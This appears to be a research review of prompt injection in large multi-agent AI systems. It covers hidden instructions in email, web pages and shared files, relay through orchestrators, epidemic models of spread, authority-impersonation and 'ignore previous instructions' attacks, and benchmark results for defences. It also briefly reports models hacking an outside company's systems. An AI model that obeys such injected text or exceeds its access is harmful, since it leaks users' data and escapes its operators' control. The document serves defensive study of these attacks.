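# Prompt injection in large multi-agent AI systems: what changes as contexts lengthen and agents multiply

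## What prompt injection is, and what grows when agent systems grow

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that reads text and continues it. The attacker places an instruction in text that the model will process, and the model carries it out as though the user had given it. An attack on a chatbot may produce a false summary of a web page. An agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools such as a browser or a file system, so an attack on one may cause it to send an email, delete a file or run a program. Companies now run agents in groups, and each agent may read a large amount of untrusted content, meaning text that neither its operator nor its user wrote or checked.

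Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the text changes what the command does. Both attacks depend on a program that mixes trusted and untrusted text. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model into producing material that its maker forbids. He warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor, when it threatens their own data.

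Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes direct injection, where a user types in malicious text, from indirect injection, where the system retrieves web pages, documents or tool outputs that contain malicious instructions. Indirect injection is the main concern for large agent systems, because every additional document gives an outsider another place to put instructions.

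### One stream of tokens

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, units of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word. It produces one token, adds it to the sequence, and produces the next. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the sequence, starting with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. When the model produces a tool call, the harness runs the tool and appends the result, and the model continues. After many steps, tool results may make up most of the sequence. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

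An LLM agent receives commands and data through the same channel. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, an article on a 2026 report by the software-security organisation OWASP, says there is no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data. Hostile text in a calendar invitation can therefore carry the same authority as the operator's instructions. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of research on agent security, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" and attribute it to the lack of any built-in, verifiable way to establish which instructions have privilege.

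Developers can reduce the confusion between instructions and data. The Frontier Model Forum describes instruction hierarchies, which define how a model should behave when the system prompt conflicts with text from users or third parties, and training agents to prioritise security. But models learn to follow such a hierarchy through training, and they can fail to follow it when they meet wording unlike anything they were trained on. A database programmer can prevent the confusion more reliably by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as data whatever it contains. According to security analyses cited by Xu and colleagues, prompt injection may remain a structural weakness of language models, and designers should build systems that can withstand some remaining confusion between instructions and data.

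### An injection in a single agent

The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that manages a user's email. In a more detailed version of that example, the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages. The model calls the mail tool, and the harness appends the text of the new messages to the sequence. One message, from an unknown sender, contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to an outside address. The sequence now contains both the user's request and the sender's. If the model acts on both, it searches the inbox, the harness appends the results, and the model calls the mail tool again to forward them. The user still gets the summary and may not notice the attack.

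Besides incoming mail, untrusted content can reach this agent through tool documentation and memory. Attackers can alter a tool's documentation, as Xu and colleagues note, and so steer an agent before it opens any messages. If the agent saves a note based on the stranger's text, the harness will load that note into later sessions, and the agent may keep acting on it long after the original email is gone.

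The email agent has all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker who gets instructions to such an agent can have it send them the private data. Removing any one of the three parts prevents this kind of theft (Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" builds on the same idea), though an attacker might still have the agent delete or corrupt something. Stolen data can leave inconspicuously, in the address of an image request or of a link that the user clicks. Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products in which he has seen attacks of this type, and reports that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route that the data took out.

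### The same attack through an orchestrator and three subagents

In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among subagents, which each carry out one part and report back. Suppose a company asks an orchestrator to compare three suppliers' prices with its current contract and request a quote from the cheapest. One subagent searches the web, another searches the company's files, and a third handles the correspondence. Each subagent has its own context window, which holds its assignment and whatever its tools return.

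One supplier's page contains a line, invisible to human visitors, stating that a quote request is valid only if the full text of the customer's current contract is attached. The web subagent copies this into its report as a requirement. The orchestrator, which never opened the page, sees the requirement only in its own subagent's report. It has the file subagent fetch the contract and the mail subagent attach it, and the supplier receives the company's confidential terms. The injected line does not look like a command. Xu and colleagues also warn of this variant, in which an attacker plants false evidence and relies on the agent's ordinary planning to produce the harmful action.

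Untrusted content can enter or travel through this small system at seven points.

| Point | Who reads the text | How an outsider's words get there |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | All four agents | A third party wrote the tool, or an attacker altered its documentation |
| Web pages | Web subagent | Anyone can publish a page |
| Company files | File subagent | Invoices, contracts and applications come from outside and stay in the folders |
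| Incoming mail | Mail subagent | Anyone with the address can write |
| Subagents' reports | Orchestrator | A subagent repeats what it has read |
| Assignments | Subagents | The orchestrator passes on something from a report |
| Shared files and memory | Any agent, in this task or a later one | An agent saves text that came from an outsider |

Tool descriptions, web pages, files and mail bring text in from outside. Reports, assignments and shared storage pass injected text, or its effect, from one agent to another. Relaying text also tends to remove the signs of where it came from, so a sentence that might arouse suspicion on an unfamiliar website looks like a finding in another agent's report. Xu and colleagues therefore include messages between agents, along with web content and tool outputs, among the inputs an agent should verify.

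The example also shows why checking each agent on its own can mislead, since the group has the whole trifecta even though no single agent does. The web subagent reads strangers' text but holds no company data. The file subagent holds the data but cannot send it anywhere. The mail subagent can send messages but cannot open the files.

A demonstration against a real product used a subagent in a different role, to send stolen data out. Willison describes how the security firm PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's programming environment, with a poisoned integration guide on the web. Instructions hidden in the guide in letters one pixel high led Google's Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, and then to send a browser subagent to a malicious site with the data.

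### How researchers measure attacks and defences

Language models do not produce the same output every time, so an injection that fails once may work on the next attempt. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Published rates may not be comparable, because one experimenter may count an attempted tool call as a success while another counts only a completed theft. In a group of agents, the rate also depends on which agent has to comply. The line on the supplier's page might get into the web subagent's report every time but rarely obtain the contract, if the orchestrator usually drops it.

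The easiest defence to add is a guard prompt, which tells the model to ignore commands in the content it reads. The guard prompt enters the same stream of tokens as the attack, so its effect depends on how much weight the model gives each. Willison accepts that a guard prompt may make the model less likely to obey an attack, but he doubts that anyone can rely on it every time, because there are endless ways to phrase a malicious instruction.

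A detector is a classifier that labels text as containing an injection or not. Its false negative rate is the share of injections it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Willison is scornful of products whose sellers claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web application security "95% is very much a failing grade". An attacker needs only one phrasing that the detector misses, and can then reuse it. Researchers therefore distinguish a fixed set of known attacks from an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence. A detector's score on the fixed set may not hold against an attacker who has tested each message on the detector first.

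False positives become a burden at high volume. The AI developer Anthropic screens every action of its internal agents before execution. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, this screening covered more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. A separate system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. These monitors look for any harmful behaviour, and the totals do not separate out injections or false alarms. Even so, the figures show that people can read only a tiny fraction of what a large system flags.

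### Four quantities that grow

The "scale" of an agent system can mean any of four quantities, and each affects the risk differently.

When an agent reads more tokens, there is more room for hostile text, and the user's request may lie further from the material the model is currently working on. But a longer context window could also help. Xu and colleagues describe agents with short windows that lost track of their original instructions, or could no longer recognise which other agents an attack had already infected.

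Each additional agent gives an attacker one more target. If the agents exchange nothing, a successful injection against one does not spread to the others.

Agents can relay an injection through their connections, and the number of connections can grow much faster than the number of agents. An orchestrator with three subagents has three links, but there would be six if all four agents could write to one another. With 64 agents, there are 63 links through a single orchestrator and 2,016 if every pair is connected. Shared files are easy to overlook when counting links, because a file that every agent can read and write connects them all without any messages.

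An agent's access determines what a successful injection can do. Xu and colleagues compare an agent to the "confused deputy" of computer security, a program that someone else tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. The standard remedy is least privilege, which gives each agent only the access its task needs. The Frontier Model Forum says that an injection that does little in a tightly confined agent could expose data or change systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. An agent may also be able to reach more than it was given access to. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI found its models had hacked the external systems of the startup Hugging Face.

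A developer can change one of these quantities without changing the others. A single agent with a very long context and access to everything has no relay problem, while a hundred connected agents with short contexts may have a serious one.

### How large current systems are

According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-3, a 2020 model, had a context window of 2,048 tokens, enough for a few pages of text. Models in use in 2026 take in far more. The window limits only what one agent can hold at a time, so a group of agents can process much more text than fits in any member's window.

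The best-documented example is in Sumner's (2026) *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, which describes how he used Anthropic's Claude model to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, so he is reporting on his employer's product. The original code had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is more than five million tokens, about 2,600 times GPT-3's window.

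He ran about 50 workflows, each a repeating loop of work and review, over 11 days. At one stage, 64 agents worked at once on about 16,000 compiler errors, in 16 loops of four. In each loop, one agent fixed the code, two reviewed the change, and one applied the corrections. All the agents cooperated and used common guides that other agents had helped to write, but the reviewers had separate context windows and saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning.

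The agents also affected each other in unplanned ways. Early on, several worked in the same copy of the code. One ran a command that set aside unfinished changes, another ran one that brought them back, and a third command discarded work altogether. Sumner had the workflow's instructions changed to forbid such commands. Later, when the agents ran demanding tests, he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system limit their memory and separate their processes. The episode shows that one agent's actions can affect others through shared files alone. It doesn't test prompt injection, because no attacker was involved and the agents worked mostly on the project's own code.

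Anthropic's own count is far larger, at roughly 30,000 agents active at any given moment in August 2026. They were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. These agents shared a platform but were not necessarily a single team, and many may never see one another's output. Anthropic does appear to account for possible interaction, since Mint reports that its monitoring is also meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across multiple agents.

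OpenAI's figures combine the two types of count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* adds that a growing share of them run four or more sessions simultaneously, counting both the agents a researcher starts and the subagents those agents start. A subagent is directly linked to the agent that launched it, while two sessions opened for unrelated tasks may share only the researcher's files and credentials. That shared access could still be enough for an injection in one session to reach the other.

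## What calculation and models of spread predict

Few experimenters have attacked hundreds of connected agents at once, so much of what people say about prompt injection at that scale rests on arithmetic and on models borrowed from epidemiology. Both need inputs, such as the chance that an agent obeys an injection. The worked examples below use round numbers for illustration unless the text names a source.

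### The chance that at least one injection works

Suppose a group of agents reads m poisoned items, meaning documents, pages or messages that contain an injection, and each item has a chance p of hijacking its reader. A single item fails with chance 1 − p. If the items succeed or fail independently, all of them fail with chance (1 − p)^m, so the chance of at least one hijack is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

A group of 200 agents that each read 50 documents reads 10,000 in total. If one document in 1,000 contains an injection, the group reads about ten injections. With p at 1%, the chance that all ten fail is about 90.4%, so the chance that at least one works is about 9.6%. A single agent that reads 50 documents will usually see no injection, and its chance of being hijacked is about 0.05%. The group's risk is nearly 200 times as high.

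The formula does not include the number of agents. One agent that read all 10,000 documents would face the same 9.6% risk if p stayed the same as its context filled up. Only experiments can show whether it does. The risk grows almost in proportion to the amount of reading while it is small, then levels off. At a p of 1%, the chance of a hijack reaches one half after 69 poisoned items and 95% after about 300.

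The example also spreads the poisoned documents evenly. A competent attacker would instead place one injection where many agents will read it, such as a shared guide. If all 200 agents read that guide, m is 200 even though only one document is poisoned, and the formula gives a chance of 87%.

### Why copies of one model may fail together

That 87% depends on the 200 readings being independent, which is doubtful when every agent runs the same model with similar instructions. An average success rate of 1% could mean that each injection works on one reading in 100, more or less at random, or that one injection in 100 works on this model every time and the other 99 never work.

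| | Each injection works on 1% of readings | 1% of injections work on every reading |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hijacked agents | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one agent is hijacked | 87% | 1% |
| Chance that all 200 are hijacked | Practically zero | 1% |

Real systems probably fall between the two columns, since a model's output varies from run to run and each agent has different text in its context. But if experimenters publish only the average over many injections, an operator can't tell the columns apart. An operator who could repair two hijacked agents in an afternoon but could not survive losing all 200 has most reason to worry about the second column. When agents' failures are correlated, the exposure formula overstates how often something goes wrong and badly understates how large the failure can be.

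Attackers can also try variants of an injection on their own copy of the model and release the one that works. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that travel between personal assistants in shared files, describes such a search by an AI agent under human supervision. The search took 4,002 test jobs to find an injection that spread among assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna. After such a search, p for the released injection may be far above the average for all the injections an attacker could have written.

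### False alarms over a million tokens

The same formula applies to detectors. Suppose a detector checks text in segments of 512 tokens and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean segments, with independent errors. It would flag 86% of clean contexts that are a million tokens long (about 1,953 segments), but only 1.6% of those that are 8,000 tokens long (about 16 segments).

To bring the figure for a million tokens down to 1%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one segment in 194,000. That is nearly 200 times lower than its starting rate, which already seems low.

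How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does with a flag. If a flag stops the agent, false alarms will stop most long jobs. If the system only removes the flagged segment, it loses on average two segments, or about 1,000 tokens out of a million, and many tasks could still be completed without them. Sending flags to human reviewers works worst. Suppose one context in 1,000 contains an injection and the detector catches 90% of them. Over 1,000 contexts, the reviewers would receive about 1,950 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones.

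*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small measured example of false alarms adding up. A language model judged whether an agent's answer was malicious. When it judged each sample once, false alarms came to 2.8% and misses to 12.5%. When it had three turns and a flag on any turn marked the sample as malicious, misses fell to 3.0% but false alarms rose to 7.9%. (These percentages and the accuracy add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all samples, not error rates in the usual sense.) If the errors were independent, false alarms would have risen to about 8%, so independence was a good approximation for false alarms.

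However, going from three checks to 1,953 is a long extrapolation, and false alarms may cluster in particular material. A security manual full of sample attacks could set off dozens, while an archive of invoices sets off none. Fewer than the calculated 86% of clean contexts would then receive a flag, but those that did would receive many.

### When spread sustains itself

Neither calculation so far accounts for agents passing an injection to one another. The reproduction number, a term from epidemiology, is the average number of other agents that one compromised agent compromises. In the simplest model, it equals the number of agents that read a compromised agent's output multiplied by the relay chance, the chance that each reader becomes compromised.

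Spread can sustain itself only when the reproduction number, the average number of agents that each compromised agent directly compromises, is above one. At a relay chance of 0.3, an agent with one reader has a reproduction number of 0.3. The first compromised agent leads on average to 0.3 more, those lead to 0.09 more, and the whole outbreak averages about 1.4 agents, including the first. With five readers per agent, the reproduction number is 1.5, so the first agent compromises 1.5 others on average, those compromise 2.25, and the tenth generation would average about 58 if enough clean agents remained.

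Adding agents does not raise the reproduction number unless it also increases how many agents read each one's output. With 200 agents in a line, each read only by the next, the number is still 0.3. Shared memory can raise it without adding agents or message channels. If all 200 agents read one file, any agent that writes to it has 199 readers, and the reproduction number rises to about 60.

When each compromised agent passes the injection to more than one other agent on average, an outbreak is possible but not certain. An agent with five readers, each with an independent 30% chance of being compromised, fails to pass the injection to any of them 17% of the time. In a very large group with these numbers, about 32% of outbreaks would die out by chance.

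An injection is less likely to survive a longer chain of relays because every relay has to succeed. At a relay chance of 0.3, it survives two relays 9% of the time and five relays 0.24% of the time. Spread can still sustain itself when every agent has five readers, because there are then 3,125 different five-step paths. Together they yield an average of about 7.6 compromised agents in the fifth generation.

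The chance may also change along the chain, because agents summarise, paraphrase or leave out parts of what they pass on. *Share-Borne AI Virus* uses a simple formula for the chance that an outbreak reaches hop h:

S(h) = S(1) × p^(h − 1)

Here p is the chance that the outbreak gets one hop further, and the fitted values ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 across four models. At 0.71, the share of surviving outbreaks halves about every two hops. At 0.98, about 83% of the outbreaks that reach the first hop would reach the tenth. These values are higher than the chance of relay over a single link would be, because the attacker's own server restored the injection's wording at each hop and an outbreak counted as having advanced if any of the compromised assistants carried it further.

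### How connections multiply

If every agent can write to every other, a group of n agents has n(n − 1) links, counting each direction separately. Six agents have 30 links and 200 agents have 39,800. Anyone checking the messages between agents has to cover every link. With 200 agents and one message per link per day, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 40 false alarms a day on clean traffic.

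Spread, though, depends less on the total number of links than on which agents read which others. The next table compares five ways to connect 200 agents, again with a relay chance of 0.3.

| Arrangement | Directed links | Readers per agent | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One line | 199 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 40 separate groups of five | 800 | 4 | 1.2, but no outbreak can leave its group |
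| One orchestrator with 199 subagents | 398 | 1 for each subagent, 199 for the orchestrator | About 4.2 |
| Everyone connected | 39,800 | 199 | About 60 |

The orchestrator's row shows why an average over all agents can mislead. These agents average about two readers each, which would suggest a reproduction number of 0.6 and no outbreak. But a compromised subagent has a 30% chance of compromising the orchestrator, and a compromised orchestrator compromises about 60 subagents, so the injection multiplies by about 18 over two steps, or 4.2 per step. Epidemiologists handle such cases with a next-generation matrix, a table of how many agents of each type one compromised agent of each type compromises. Its largest eigenvalue, the long-run growth factor when the matrix is applied repeatedly, replaces the single reproduction number.

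Dividing agents into groups limits the spread of an injection only if the groups are really separate. Sumner's 64 agents worked in loops of four, with 192 directed links within the loops instead of the 4,032 there would be if all 64 were connected to each other. But the loops all used the same guides, so a poisoned copy could have reached every loop.

Whether extra links raise the reproduction number also depends on how agents use them. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) compares two cases. If every link carries the same amount of traffic, an agent with more links exposes more readers, and the reproduction number rises. If each agent can send only a fixed number of messages, every new reader reduces the traffic on its other links. An agent that can send five messages, each with a relay chance of 0.3, has a reproduction number of 1.5 whether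 it has five possible readers or 50. This limit doesn't apply to a shared file, because an agent writes to it once and everyone can read it.

The first case matched a small experiment by Niu and colleagues with six copies of the model grok-4.3. The average number of agents that took up a false claim directly from the first agent rose from 0.67 with two links per agent to 1.67 with five. The claims were factual errors, not prompt injections.

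An operator cannot cut every link, because agents also use messages to correct one another. The same paper calculates this trade-off for 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time and decide by majority vote. An agent needs answers from 16 others to reach 90% accuracy. With the paper's illustrative values for traffic and a one-in-three chance of adopting an error, the reproduction number is 0.64 at 16 links and reaches one at 25. If the chance of adoption is two in three, the reproduction number is 1.28 at 16 links, and no network in the model can reach 90% accuracy while keeping it below one. The calculation treats the agents' answers as independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so extra links might improve accuracy less in practice.

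The reproduction number's threshold of one is also less sharp in a small group than in theory. Niu and colleagues simulated the 32 agents 500 times at each setting. An error reached at least seven of them in 4.6% of runs at a reproduction number of 0.64, and in 19.6% at 1.2.

A more detailed breakdown shows where a defender can act. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) splits each entry of the next-generation matrix into five factors: the contact rate, the time a compromised agent stays active, and the chances that a message arrives, that it works, and that its effect persists. Suppose a compromised agent contacts ten others an hour for three hours, half the messages arrive, a fifth of those work, and half of those have a lasting effect, giving a product of 1.5. If the operator detects the agent and revokes its credentials after one hour instead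 of three, the product falls to 0.5 without changing the model.

### Agent Smith

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) took the epidemic model furthest, with simulations of up to a million agents. The attack used an image. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads both pictures and text. Each had a role, a short memory of recent conversation and an album of ten pictures.

In every round, the software divided the agents at random into questioners and answerers and paired them off. Each questioner wrote a plan, retrieved the picture in its album that best matched it, and sent the picture to its partner with a question. The answerer replied and saved the picture in its own album.

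The attackers slightly altered a picture, either across all its pixels or only along its border. Using full access to the model, they optimised the alteration so that the picture would be retrieved whatever the plan was and would make both questioner and answerer produce a chosen harmful text. An answerer that saved the picture would then send it on when it became the questioner in a later round. In Willison's terms this was a jailbreak, but in one test the harmful text was a tool call, so the method could also trigger actions.

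The infection equation follows from the pairing. Let c be the share of agents that carry the picture. Let β be the chance that a questioner with the picture passes it to an answerer without it, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, which happens when newer pictures push it out of the album. In a random pair, the questioner carries the picture and the answerer does not with chance c(1 − c). There are half as many pairs as agents, so new carriers make up βc(1 − c)/2 of the population per round, while γc lose the picture:

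dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

At the start c is tiny and 1 − c is nearly one, so the share of carriers grows only if β is greater than 2γ. This is the same as requiring a reproduction number above 1. A carrier asks the questions in half the rounds, so it infects β/2 others per round, and it carries the picture for 1/γ rounds on average, which gives a reproduction number of β/(2γ). Above the threshold, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, the reproduction number is 4 and three quarters of the agents eventually carry the picture. If γ rises to 0.4, the picture dies out. Gu and colleagues concluded that any defence that brings β down to 2γ or less will eventually clear the infection, but they had no such defence.

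The time to infect most of a population grows only with the logarithm of its size. With β at 1 and no recovery, the paper uses the continuous equation to get about 14 more rounds for a billion agents than for a million. Counting round by round gives about 17, because the number of carriers can grow by at most half in each round.

In a run with 256 agents and one altered picture, 89% of the agents had produced the exact harmful text at least once by round 16, and more than 99% by round 24. The run used the harder of two settings, in which conversation was more varied. An attacker who jailbroke one agent per round would have reached an eighth of the group in 32 rounds.

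To save computing time in the million-agent run, the researchers started with the picture in 1,024 albums instead of one. Almost all agents had produced the text before round 32. The paper's opening figure, however, describes a single starting agent. By the same logarithmic rule, starting from one agent should add perhaps 14 to 17 rounds, which would raise the headline number but leave the conclusion about rapid spread largely unchanged.

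In tests more directly relevant to prompt injection, Gu and colleagues tried written instructions that urged agents to produce and spread the harmful text. Neither these nor instructions written into a picture infected any agents. *Agent Smith* therefore provides little evidence about how text spreads, and LLaVA-1.5 is in any case far less capable than the models companies use in 2026.

Some attacks with a narrower altered border failed because the agents stopped producing the exact text the attacker wanted, even though the picture kept passing from album to album. An injection can thus spread widely and do little harm, and anyone who counts only harmful outputs may miss the agents that still carry it.

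Mixing models gave no protection in the one case the researchers tried. They built half the agents on LLaVA-1.5 and half on another open model, InstructBLIP, and optimised the picture against both. Nearly all the agents of both types were compromised. The researchers had full access to both models, so the test doesn't show whether including a model unknown to them would have kept the agents from failing together.

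The random pairing is the assumption that least resembles a company's agent system. Each agent was equally likely to meet any other, and every conversation included retrieving a picture and passing it on. An agent at work mostly writes to the same few others, and once those are compromised, its messages compromise no new agents. In the 30-agent simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where assistants met only through the files their users exchanged, the number of compromised assistants grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially.

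Later work shows how much the predictions of such models depend on the assumed recovery rate and number of connections. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects the spread of a self-propagating attack with a similar equation. It assumes five active connections per agent and a 5% chance per cycle that a person or program cleans a compromised agent. The resulting reproduction numbers are 21 to 32, which predict a near-total takeover. Working backwards through its formulas gives attack success rates of roughly 39% to 83%. With the same success rates, the reproduction numbers would be only 1.6 to 2.4 if half the compromised agents recovered in each cycle. If each agent also had only one connection, they would be 0.5 to 0.9, and the attack would die out.

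### The Cowpox defence

A year after *Agent Smith*, Wu and colleagues published Cowpox to supply the missing defence. They reasoned that nobody could install protection on every agent in a huge and mixed population, so their defender controls only a few. When a protected agent receives the harmful picture and its detector flags the resulting answer, the agent makes a "cure". This is another altered picture, which ranks above the harmful one in retrieval but leads to ordinary answers. The cure then spreads through the same conversations as the attack.

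Mathematically, the share of infected agents goes to zero in the long run if infected agents are cured at a higher rate than cured agents are reinfected. The researchers also argue that the defender has the easier task, since a cure only has to rank high, while the harmful picture has to rank high and also produce the harmful text.

In a test with 128 agents, the share misbehaving at any one time reached 99% or more without protection. When four of the agents were protected, that share peaked at 55% to 78%, depending on the attack, and had fallen to about 3% or less by round 50. The protection helped agents recover more than it prevented misbehavior, since 84% to 92% of them had misbehaved at least once by round 32. With 16 protected agents, the peak was still close to 40%. If a compromised agent can send out a confidential contract in its first round, recovering twenty rounds later will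 not undo the leak.

Wu and colleagues also let the attacker respond. The attacker used a captured cure to build a new harmful picture that ranked above the cure, and released the picture in round 65. The second wave was much smaller than the first, which is encouraging, but this is only one attack of this type.

They acknowledge that they ran all their tests in the *Agent Smith* environment, but expect the method to work wherever such attacks do. There is reason to doubt this for text, because the cure works by being retrieved instead of the harmful content. When a subagent's report goes straight into the orchestrator's context, no retrieval step chooses between messages, so a harmless message would not push out the harmful one beside it.

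### What the models need from measurement

The calculations are mathematically sound, but their conclusions are only as accurate as their inputs. The chance p in the exposure formula is hard to estimate when it is small. If a tester tries an injection 100 times and the agent never obeys, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The risk for a group that reads ten poisoned documents could then be anywhere from zero to 26%. It would take about 1,000 attempts without a success to lower that upper limit to 3%, and the result would apply only to the injection tested.

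When the reproduction number is near 1, a small error in the relay chance can reverse the prediction. With five readers per agent, a relay chance of 0.15 gives a reproduction number of 0.75, and the outbreak fades. A relay chance of 0.25 gives 1.25, and the outbreak may grow. An experiment with a few dozen trials cannot reliably distinguish these two relay chances.

A system's design may not list every connection, so an operator may not be able to use it to count the readers. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined publicly available software for testing agents. In one case they passed data between two test environments that were supposed to be separate, because the software had placed both on the same default network. They argue for measuring separately how often unsafe behaviour begins, how often agents come into contact and how often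 the recipient adopts the behaviour. Their experiments covered only parts of this, and they say they have not demonstrated a self-sustaining cascade.

Even an accurate average reproduction number can hide which agents cause most of the spread. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the early reproduction number was between 1.3 and 2.1, but 53% of the compromised assistants compromised no others, and the most prolific fifth accounted for 69% of the spread. A defender who knew only the average would have no reason to start with the few files that everybody reads.

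The standard equations also assume that compromised agents act independently and that conditions stay steady long enough to measure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists features of real fleets that break these assumptions, including shared back-end systems, shared credentials, defenders who adapt and connections that change over time. It presents its worked values as illustrations of the method, not predictions. Shared credentials fit the equations especially poorly because an attacker who steals one from a single agent may gain the access of all the others that hold it, without any agent relaying the attack.

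## Experiments that lengthen the context

The exposure formula assumes that p, the chance that one poisoned item hijacks its reader, doesn't depend on how much else the agent has read. Experimenters can test this by running a prompt that contains an injection, then running it again with harmless text added. If the injection succeeds more often, a longer context adds risk even when the number of poisoned items stays the same. If it succeeds less often, the formula overstates the danger.

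Comparing an existing set of short test cases with a new set of long ones is easier, but the tasks and attacks then usually change along with the length, and any of these changes could explain a difference in the results.

### The same questions at two lengths

In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) avoided this problem by asking models the same questions about short and long passages. They started with 900 questions, each with a short passage that contained the answer. GPT-5.4-mini picked out the sentence with the answer, then expanded the text on either side of it to between 1,500 and 2,000 words without revealing the answer. This worked for 694 questions. The long passages average 4,032 words, and the longest has 5,837 tokens. They are many times longer than the originals but fill only a small part of the context window of a model in use in 2026.

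The injections were instructions to do something unrelated, such as write an advertisement for shoes. They came in five fixed styles, from a bare command to an invented conversation that gradually shifts from the passage's topic to the attacker's. The table gives the average attack success rate over the five styles, first for the short passages and then for the long ones.

| Defence | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B |
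|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% → 87.4% | 70.5% → 75.5% | 76.5% → 73.5% |
| Reminder: tells the model not to follow instructions in the data | 89.8% → 85.5% | 43.1% → 81.4% | 70.5% → 71.4% |
| Instructional: warns the model about malicious content | 85.9% → 87.5% | 51.1% → 80.4% | 64.7% → 59.2% |
| Spotlight: marks off the untrusted text | 74.4% → 61.8% | 56.6% → 58.0% | 61.2% → 52.2% |
| Sandwich: repeats the user's question after the passage | 61.6% → 52.2% | 29.4% → 25.5% | 32.6% → 27.7% |

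Without a defence, context length made little difference. The rate changed by at most about five points, and on one model it fell. So a constant p is a reasonable approximation for an undefended model over this range.

On Llama-3.1-70B, however, the two guard prompts, Reminder and Instructional, helped only with short passages, where they lowered the success rate by 27 and 19 points. With long passages, the model followed injections slightly more often than it did without a guard prompt.

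Phan and colleagues' explanation, that longer contexts dilute the guard prompts, ought to apply to all three models, but the other two show little sign of dilution. Neither guard prompt helped Llama-3.2-3B much even with short passages, so it had little protection to lose. On Qwen3-30B, the Instructional prompt had a modest benefit of about 12 points with short passages and 14 with long ones.

The averages also don't show how much the results differed between attacks. With Reminder in place, fake conversation turns succeeded against the 70B model 23% of the time in short passages and 89% of the time in long ones. The drifting conversation succeeded against Reminder 93% of the time even in short passages.

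Sandwich worked somewhat better with long passages on every model. The repeated question makes up a smaller share of a long prompt, just as a guard prompt does, but it still comes right before the model's answer. This suggests that a safeguard's distance from the answer matters as well as its share of the text. However, Sandwich repeats the question while Reminder warns about instructions, so the different wording could also explain the result.

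### Reviewing whole documents

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used much longer texts, of the kinds companies already ask language models to judge. The four tasks were to review a scientific paper, screen a résumé, review a code change and summarise an email thread. GPT-5 wrote 100 documents for each task, and the researchers repeated the main tests on real material, including rejected conference papers and emails from the energy company Enron. The documents ranged from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Depending on the task, the attacker wanted the model to rate the paper 8 or 9 out of 9, shortlist the candidate, approve the code change, or include a link of the attacker's choice in the email summary.

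In the most effective handwritten attack, the attacker posed as an authority. In the paper-review version, the attacker wrote as the conference chairs, claiming that they had already accepted the paper, listing awards it had supposedly won, and warning that a score below 8 would make the review invalid. Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-5.6 gave the attacker's preferred outcome 61% of the time, compared with 8% without an attack. For the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 98% and 10%.

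The wording of the attack mattered a great deal. On email summaries, a combination of standard tricks, such as "ignore previous instructions", worked on the older model GPT-4o only 3% of the time, while the authority attack worked 69% of the time. Testing only the standard tricks would have made the model look nearly safe.

Liu and colleagues then tested three defences. Meta SecAlign 8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training to resist injections. PromptLocate uses a detector to decide whether a text contains an injection, then finds the injected part and removes it. SecInfer uses extra computation while the model answers. On three older benchmarks, where contexts run from tens to a few hundred tokens, all three defences kept attack success to 1% or less. On the new benchmark, attack success averaged 78% against Meta SecAlign, 45% against PromptLocate and 91% against SecInfer.

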